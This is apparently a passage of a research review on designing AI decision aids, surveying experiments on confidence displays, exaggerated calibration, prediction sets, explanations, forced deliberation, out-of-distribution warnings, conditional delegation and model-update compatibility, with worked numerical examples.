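Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this idea in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. In one group, the visible cards were biased towards the AI's estimate. If the pile contained more red cards than the AI's probability implied, participants tended to see too few red cards, which made the AI's error harder to notice.

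The maximum alignment error in this group was 0.20, compared with 0.06 when the visible cards were a fair sample and 0.10 when they were biased away from the AI's estimate. Among participants whose first guess was not the best, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in this group. The groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. In a fourth group, the researchers kept the misleading cards but adjusted the AI's scores using earlier players' confidence. This reduced the error to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

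Alignment may also help people learn when to follow an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can use perfect alignment to find the best decision policy more efficiently. Its tests on data from two studies with people suggest that weaker alignment can be enough.

### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people make too little use of good advice, a developer could compensate by exaggerating the model's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. The method has three steps:

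1. Record how people change their answers after seeing advice. In the first round, they changed them about half the time.
2. Train one neural network to predict whether a person will respond to the advice, and another to predict by how much.
3. Use these networks to find the change in displayed confidence that should most improve people's final answers.

If A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in its answer, the displayed confidence is

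g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(αA + β)]),

where α and β are fitted values of at least zero. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a score of 60% becomes 80% and a score of 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer stays the same.

In tests with 50 new participants per task, exaggerated scores improved accuracy and confidence on nearly all tasks. When the same formula was tested with people in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original scores. The gains were larger on tasks where the AI was more accurate.

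The approach assumes that the AI is usually better than the user. On a yes-or-no question where the two disagree, exactly one is right. If exaggeration makes a user follow an extra 10% of the AI's answers in these disagreements, regardless of which are right, then

change in accuracy = 10% × (AI's accuracy − user's accuracy).

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time, exaggerating the AI's confidence produces a gain of 2 percentage points. If a distribution shift lowers the AI's accuracy to 60%, the exaggeration produces a loss of 1 point. The loss could be larger in practice, because distribution shifts often already make models overconfident.

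This may help explain why overconfidence did harm in the city experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues. Their AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone, while the AI in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tests was right 78% to 90% of the time. Fregosi and colleagues cite their own results as a warning against exaggeration, but those results apply only loosely, because their misleading labels gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones, whereas exaggeration preserves the order of the scores.

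The method also depends on users responding to scores in a fixed way. If users learned how the displayed scores related to accuracy, as people did with immediate feedback in the dot experiment, they could undo the exaggeration. If they only heard that the scores were inflated, they might start rejecting good advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use. They also did not test it on experts or study how people adapt to it over time.

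### Percentages, frequencies and categories

People interpret the same percentage differently. Fregosi and colleagues chose three confidence labels partly because one earlier study treated 75% as high and another treated it as medium. Labels are easy to read but lose information, since outputs that are right 80% and 99% of the time may both count as "high". A frequency such as "9 times out of 10" keeps the number.

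None of the experiments described here compared these three formats on the same task, so they don't show which works best. For numerical predictions, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Bhatt and colleagues in which people made better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone.

### Prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Unlike a fixed-length list, a conformal set is longer when the model is less certain.

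Prediction sets may be less useful than a percentage when the model is working well. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, four of them ordinary and 12 heavily altered with effects such as blur, snow or frost. One group had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top 10 answers with their probabilities, or a set of labels designed to include the correct one 95% of the time.

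On ordinary images, people were less accurate with sets than with the probability displays. The model's top answer was right about 82% of the time, and a longer list may have made that answer harder to pick out. On altered images, people did better with sets. The sets were longer and still usually contained the correct label, while the probabilities were less reliable.

Prediction sets can also be too long to use. Even among 25,000 ordinary images, about 5% had sets of more than 60 labels. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked participants what they would pay for each display. The amounts were roughly equal, so participants did not seem to recognise where sets helped them.

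It is also unclear how a rational person should use a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the optimal use "underdefined". A doctor given a set containing both "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage" can't tell from it whether the chance of a haemorrhage is 20% or 70%, and needs that number to weigh a missed haemorrhage against an unnecessary check.

One way to avoid the problem is to let users choose only from the set. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people restricted to the set tended to be more accurate than people who could choose any of 16 labels, provided the model was well calibrated. But if a distribution shift caused the set to omit the correct label, the restriction would force even users who knew the answer to choose a wrong one.

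## Explanations, second opinions and enforced deliberation

A confidence score can help users decide which outputs to doubt, but it doesn't show what might be wrong with them. Designers have tried adding reasons for the output, a second assessment to compare it with, or a step that makes users think before they accept it. These additions are meant to help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but they may just make users more or less willing to accept all advice.

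### People with AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. To compare results across tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

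On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The table uses this stricter comparison.

| Experiments | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
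| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Only 34 of the results concerned creating content, so the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which probably makes cases like the hotel reviews more common.

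Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across the 106 experiments. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so the average could hide settings in which explanations help.

### Explanations that persuade

Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was more accurate still, so people could improve simply by accepting more of its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered law school admission questions, and the AI was right 65% of the time. Each group had about 100 people, who received feedback after every answer.

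Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further gain. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the reasons for the answer. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones.

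On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors there without help, and may have learned from them to be more careful.

Bansal and colleagues also tested an adaptive display that gave reasons for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and reasons for both possible answers when it was not. Encouraging doubt about the less confident answers was sensible, because in each review task those 25 answers included seven of the AI's eight errors. Participants accepted fewer of those answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25, and participants who doubted it had to work out for themselves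 which answers were correct.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the answer quick to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

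- In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest ones, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced over-reliance and also improved accuracy.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were harder to follow. Over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.
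- Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In a simple version of this idea, a user checks an answer when

p × v > k,

where p is the chance that the check will reveal an error, v is the value of avoiding that error and k is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five and a check always reveals the error, checking is worth 10 cents with the larger bonus but only a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. An easier explanation lowers k. A more accurate AI lowers p, so users have less reason to check it.

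This account can reconcile the maze results with those of Bansal and colleagues. A participant can check a highlighted path without solving the maze, but can't tell from highlighted phrases alone whether a review is positive overall, so a careful participant still has to read the rest. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that reading an explanation of a text question takes about as much effort as answering the question. If an explanation saves no effort, people may treat it as a sign that the AI is competent instead of checking it.

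The maze explanations made wrong answers easier to catch because each wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A real model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and then even a careful reader may miss the error.

### A second opinion on used cars

A second opinion gives users something to compare the advice with. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience with used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The AI model GPT-5.1 had made three assessments of each car, one from its photographs, one from technical details such as mileage, and one from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, which served as the advice. Depending on their group, they also saw the two partial assessments, a written explanation, or both.

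Three car experts had decided the correct answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and partial assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
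| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these, with each assessment explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants with the fullest display did best because they followed more of the advice, most of which was right. They also overruled less of the wrong advice. Calculated over all cases, these rates imply a detection score d′ of 0.31 for the simplest display and 0.38 for the fullest. With only 240 pieces of wrong advice per group, chance could easily produce that difference.

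The AI's advice was right in 75% of cases, so accepting all of it would have given 75% correct decisions. Across the four groups, participants overruled right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. That amounts to 28% of the right advice (20.8 / 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25). Overruling lost them 20.8 percentage points and gained them 9.7, leaving 63.9% of their decisions correct. To gain from overruling an AI this accurate, they would have had to overrule wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice.

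Displaying the partial assessments changed participants' behaviour when the two agreed, but made practically no difference when they conflicted. Participants who saw the agreement followed 80% of right advice, compared with 71% when the display hid it, and overruled 25% of wrong advice, compared with 38%. They apparently took agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Even separately trained networks can share errors, as those in the Ensembled Monitoring Model did.

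The effects on overall accuracy were small. In the preregistered test, the benefit was significant for explanations (p = 0.025, one-sided) but not for partial assessments (p = 0.074). The researchers deliberately removed any link between conflict and error, so the experiment can't show how people would respond if conflict were a real sign of error, as it may be in deployed systems. Participants also received no feedback from which to learn what a conflict meant.

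Other work cited in the paper found that people relied less on an AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. The paper suggests showing partial assessments only when they conflict, and telling users how reliable the advice is in those cases. Participants in this experiment saw no such message, but one such as "when the photographs and the technical details conflict, the advice is right 60% of the time" would at least give users a reason to look again.

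### Making users think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

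In one design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the table combines them and compares them with results from displays that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

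| Result for the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right choice overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced deliberation reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants also followed correct suggestions less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forced deliberation and 72% with an immediate suggestion.

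A 30-second wait per case would take 50 minutes a day from someone who handles 100 cases. The effect on satisfaction is less clear. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly from those of people who saw suggestions immediately. The more participants liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. This correlation doesn't show that a design must be unpleasant to be effective, since people who readily accept advice may also like the system that gives it.

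The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forced deliberation raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found that deciding before seeing the AI's prediction can make over-reliance worse. The study recruited 300 people and analysed the results of 298. Participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest had to make their own first.

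Deciding first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%, according to the fitted model. Participants who decided first also took longer to finish the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Average final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view. Careful thought may also help more in some tasks than in others. Someone who looks carefully at a photograph of a meal can see that the AI has missed the rice, but thinking longer about a student's grades may not reveal that the student will drop out. The result also rests on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for everyone. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment with veterinary radiologists in which deciding first made them less likely to agree with the AI, so the effect probably depends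 on the task and the users.

### Adapting to the user's trust

Slowing down every decision wastes time on cases where the user would have decided well anyway. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) proposed intervening only when a user's trust was very low or very high. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. They decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

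These trust ratings predicted whether doctors would accept a diagnosis that differed from their own. When their trust was high, doctors who disagreed with a wrong diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried several responses:

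- When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. This reduced under-reliance.
- When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance.
- A 10-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high.
- A message that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds did not help when trust was low.

Explanations worked less well when everyone saw them all the time, and on the diagnosis task, constantly showing supporting explanations lowered accuracy. In a test with 60 people and a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, adapting explanations to users' trust reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65% to 44% and over-reliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. On questions where the user and the model initially disagreed, accuracy when trust was low or high rose from 58% to 68%.

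The explanations may have changed people's trust, so the low-trust cases in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or questions, which could account for some of that difference.

The system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it, which is hard to get. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar information, but the best F1 score for detecting either low or high trust was only 0.50. In practice, the system would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust it, which takes time and could annoy them. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a system that models trust could manipulate users, and they advise telling users that it models their trust.

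### Teaching users where the model fails

Another approach is to tell users which kinds of cases the model handles badly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of clear photographs and 50% of blurred ones, and a user is right on 75% of both. If half the photographs are blurred, the model alone is right 70% of the time and the user alone 75%. A user who follows the model only on clear photographs is right 82.5% of the time, without having to find a flaw in any individual output.

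A behaviour description states a model's accuracy on one kind of case. Some participants in the bird and hotel review experiment by Cabrera and colleagues saw such descriptions, but the results that Vaccaro and colleagues quote do not isolate the descriptions' effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. Someone has to measure accuracy in each subgroup to write behaviour descriptions, and repeat the measurements after deployment to keep them correct.

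Users might also discover the model's weaknesses from experience if they learn which decisions were right. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. A typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice. In studies that offered explanations, the results differed according to whether participants also received feedback:

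| Design | Results | Effect compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback could help people learn which explanations to believe. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback and outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did equally well with and without explanations. Feedback may therefore help people use an AI whether or not it provides explanations. Feedback also requires prompt and accurate labels, which many deployed systems lack.

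### Matching the method to the task

An explanation that helps with one kind of problem may be useless for another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, from April 2026, compared several kinds of help on law school admission questions and on visual puzzles in which people find the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each task, and each group had 20 university students. These are the results for the law questions:

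| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept advice. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

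On the visual puzzles, students were right 25% of the time without help and between 54% and 61% of the time with the AI. Adding a written explanation, a map of influential parts of the image or a list of probabilities made no significant difference. Students shown probabilities had the highest average accuracy, while those given written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. In a separate test with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. After an explanation, their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

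The contrast fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. A law question and its explanation are both verbal arguments, so a reader can compare them step by step. A reader checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. A good written explanation is therefore a sensible first thing to test for verbal reasoning, while the answer alone, perhaps with probabilities, may be enough for visual puzzles.

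The two tasks also used different models and explanations, so the experiment can't show that the difference between words and pictures was the cause. The language model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the law questions, which made displaying the probabilities less useful there. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues and did not help significantly in either experiment, so the quality or style of an explanation may matter as much as the task.

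A designer can also let the AI decide some cases without asking the user. For the visual puzzles, the researchers used the students' existing answers to calculate how accurate the results would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same students made every decision. The researchers did not test this rule with new participants. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average result was slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

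## Telling users that an input is unfamiliar or the model has changed

Most experiments on confidence scores and explanations used a model whose accuracy stayed the same. In deployment, a user may face an input unlike the source data, a model that has become less accurate, or a new version with different strengths. A system could tell users about any of these, but this helps only if they would otherwise miss the change and if knowing about it improves their decisions.

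### Whether users notice unaided

Users may not notice when a case is unfamiliar to the model, or may even trust the model more on such cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more on out-of-distribution cases, although it was less accurate on them.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found a more mixed pattern. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short online biography described. The researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 for reoffending) and on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter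 biographies were unfamiliar. For each task, 1,296 crowd workers each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares the model with the one-sixth of participants who had no AI help.

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
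| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The other participants trained with the model's predictions and explanations, and most of them also saw these while making their decisions. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and some groups slightly outperformed the model at predicting broken release terms, though not significantly. Much of the narrowing came from the model's decline. On the release-terms task, the model's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people working alone.

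People agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar cases. But agreement also fell among participants who answered without seeing the model's predictions, so people and the model may simply judge young defendants differently. On the reoffending task, only one of the three groups that could see the predictions agreed with them significantly less on unfamiliar cases. On biographies, people agreed with the model slightly more often when the text was unfamiliar.

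An interactive tool let participants change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests and see how the prediction changed. They found it more useful than fixed explanations in both defendant tasks, but it did not make them more accurate or less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

People may miss a model's decline partly because of how they judge it when they rarely learn the right answers. In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance depended on how often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. A radiologist who judges a detector by large, obvious haemorrhages would therefore notice if it began to miss those, but might not notice if a new scanner made it miss only faint ones.

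It is also hard to predict how much a user's judgement will add after a shift. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined whether the relation between people's errors and a language model's errors, once measured on one set of prediction tasks, can be reused on another. It found that the relation can change with the tasks in ways that are difficult to anticipate. It also tracked

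Cov(h, a) / Var(a),

where h is a person's prediction and a the model's. This is the average amount by which the person's prediction rises when the model's rises by one unit. On a forecasting benchmark, large changes in this number sometimes coincided with changes in how well the measured relation carried over. Because the calculation needs no labels, an operator could monitor it, but only if users recorded their own predictions before seeing the model's.

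### Warnings and endorsements

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether labelling cases as unusual or typical helps people correct a model's numerical predictions. They hypothesised that people adjust the predictions by too similar an amount in both kinds of case, a pattern they call naïve adjusting behaviour. The adjustments should be larger on unusual cases, where the model must extrapolate beyond its training data.

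Suppose a model's sales forecasts are 2 units too low on ordinary days and 10 units too low on holidays, which the training data did not include. If a manager adds 5 units on ordinary days and 7 on holidays, the corrected forecasts are 3 units too high on ordinary days and 3 units too low on holidays.

*Warnings and Endorsements*, which the journal *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* published, reports three experiments:

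- In the first, conducted online, some participants saw a mixture of typical and unusual cases, while others saw only one kind. Participants with the mixture ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction, or about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far.
- In the second, a warning told participants when a case had unusual feature values, and an endorsement told them when the values were typical. Warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%.
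- The third added cases with values just outside the range of the training data, such as a patient of 81 when the oldest patient in the data was 80. Warnings and endorsements still helped.

The first experiment indicates that people can find a reasonable correction when all the cases are alike, but struggle to switch between two corrections. The messages help them switch. In the sales example, a manager who gets warnings might add 4 on ordinary days and 8 on holidays, and be off by 2 units instead of 3. If the manager also gets endorsements, the corrections might be 3.5 and 8.5, which halves the original error. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases would still be 1.2 to 1.4 times as far from the best prediction as those who saw only one kind.

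Surprisingly, combining warnings with endorsements worked better than warnings alone. If every unusual case carries a warning, a case without one must be typical, so an endorsement adds no information. People apparently don't fully make that inference. Dixon and colleagues saw something similar in students who kept checking a gauge although their alarm never missed a failure.

Giving good warnings would be harder in a deployed system. The warnings are based on the assumption that the model does worse on unusual values, but some models extrapolate well, and some features hardly affect the prediction. An endorsement can also falsely reassure users. In the recession from the earlier bank example, the applications look normal, so the software would endorse them all while the model's accuracy fell. When the decision is yes or no, the user has to accept or reject the output rather than adjust it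 slightly, and a warning doesn't indicate which is right.

General appeals for caution are less promising. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a report from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image classification experiments in which Peters and Scharlau deliberately lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The difference from the warnings above fits the distinction between discrimination and readiness to accept advice. A message attached to particular cases can help users tell where to doubt the model, but a general call for scepticism does not help them tell good advice from bad.

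### Familiarity scores in health apps

Unfamiliar inputs are a particular problem for health apps because untrained people collect the data. They may photograph a lesion in poor light or record a cough on a phone with a different microphone. Park and colleagues, who tested the skin lesion classifier described earlier, found even larger drops in accuracy in two other models. A lung sound classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on its own test data to 2% on recordings from a different stethoscope. For a model that detects Parkinson's disease from movement, accuracy fell from 82% to 27% on data from healthy people imitating patients.

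In one user study, researchers converted the output of an out-of-distribution detector into a "confidence score" and showed it to participants. The score helped participants act only on results with high scores and disregard those with low ones. Participants also said they were more willing to make medical decisions with a model that displayed the score. The study measured trust and willingness to act, so it doesn't establish that participants' decisions became more accurate or that their health improved.

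The score's name could mislead people, because the score measures only how familiar the input is. The skin lesion classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar images. If the app flagged the 5% of familiar images that look least typical, and errors were no more common among them than among the rest, 76 of the 80 errors in 1,000 familiar images would have a reassuringly high score. "This photograph is unlike those the app was tested on" would be a more accurate message than "low confidence". It would also help users see what to do next, which is to take another photograph in better light and, if the message returns, see a doctor.

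### Deciding in advance where the model may act

With conditional delegation, people don't have to judge every output. Before deployment, they define the kinds of cases in which they trust the model, and the system acts on the model's outputs only in those cases. Other cases go to a person, a different model or no one, depending on the application. This approach suits large numbers of minor decisions, such as moderating social media comments.

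In the version that Lai and colleagues tested, a participant acting as moderator searches for a keyword, looks at the model's predictions for comments that contain it, and decides whether the model handles them well enough. If so, the keyword becomes a rule. After deployment, the system reports a comment only if it contains one of the keywords and the model predicts it is toxic. Moderators on Reddit already write keyword rules for an automatic tool, but those rules can't distinguish friendly swearing from abuse.

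Suppose 1,000 comments contain a certain insult and 400 of them are toxic. A plain keyword rule reports all 1,000, so its precision (the share of reports that are right) is 40%. If the model predicts that 450 of these comments are toxic and 360 of those predictions are right, delegating to the model raises precision to 80% and still catches 90% of the toxic comments.

The experiment had 240 crowd workers and two models, one trained on comments from the same community and one trained on different data. Participants' rules led to higher precision than either model had alone, but delegation outperformed the plain keyword rules only with the model trained on the same community. A poor model misses toxic comments that the keyword alone would have caught, and the comments it does flag may be only slightly more likely to be toxic. If the model in the example flagged only 200 comments and was right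 about 90, the precision would be 45%, but 310 of the 400 toxic comments would get through.

The rules therefore reduced but did not eliminate the damage from a distribution shift. They can also go out of date, because a region that was safe when the moderator reviewed it may become unsafe when people start using a word differently. An operator could check for this by labelling a random sample of reports for each rule and monitoring each rule's precision separately.

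Describing the AI's behaviour to users is a gentler alternative because it leaves each decision to them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds, and found that the descriptions could make joint human-AI decisions more accurate.

### Updates that break what users have learned

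An update that improves a model overall can still change which inputs it handles reliably. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update that increases a model's accuracy can make a person and the model perform worse together if what the person has learned about when to trust the model no longer holds.

Suppose a doctor has learned that a model is always right on clear scans but unreliable on blurred ones. The doctor accepts its output on clear scans and reads the blurred ones personally, with 90% accuracy. The vendor then releases a new version:

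| Right answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| On 50 clear scans | 50 | 42 |
| On 50 blurred scans | 30 | 43 |
| Model alone, all 100 scans | 80 | 85 |
| Doctor and model, with the doctor's old habits | 95 | 87 |

The model gets five more scans right, but the doctor and the model together get eight fewer right. A simple measure of the problem is

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

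If the new model is still right on 28 of the 30 blurred scans that the old one got right, its compatibility is (42 + 28) / 80, or 88%. Eight of the ten new errors are on clear scans, where the doctor doesn't look for them. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, so a vendor should compare the two versions case by case before a release.

Telling the doctor about the update helps only partly. If the doctor responds by reading every scan, and is also 90% accurate on clear ones, they get 90 right answers instead of 87 but read twice as many scans. Keeping the old model would have given 95. A notice can correct the part of the loss caused by the doctor's outdated beliefs, but the rest remains because the new model has no group of scans on which it is always right.

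A developer could take such behaviour into account when training the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, assume that a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving a case personally costs an additional λ in effort. If the user is right with probability a, accepting an output with calibrated confidence p is worthwhile when

p − β(1 − p) ≥ a − β(1 − a) − λ,

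which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

For a user who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user solves the case alone, and the model's accuracy doesn't affect the result. A developer can therefore trade accuracy on those cases for more cases that the user can safely accept.

The researchers trained models to maximise this value directly. For a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%, while the expected value per case rose from 0.69 to 0.76. But the value based on whether the decisions were right fell from 0.80 to about 0.77. The expected value rises when a model is more confident in a correct answer, so it can rise without better decisions. The calculation also assumed idealised users who knew exactly how far to trust the model's confidence, and did not test real people.

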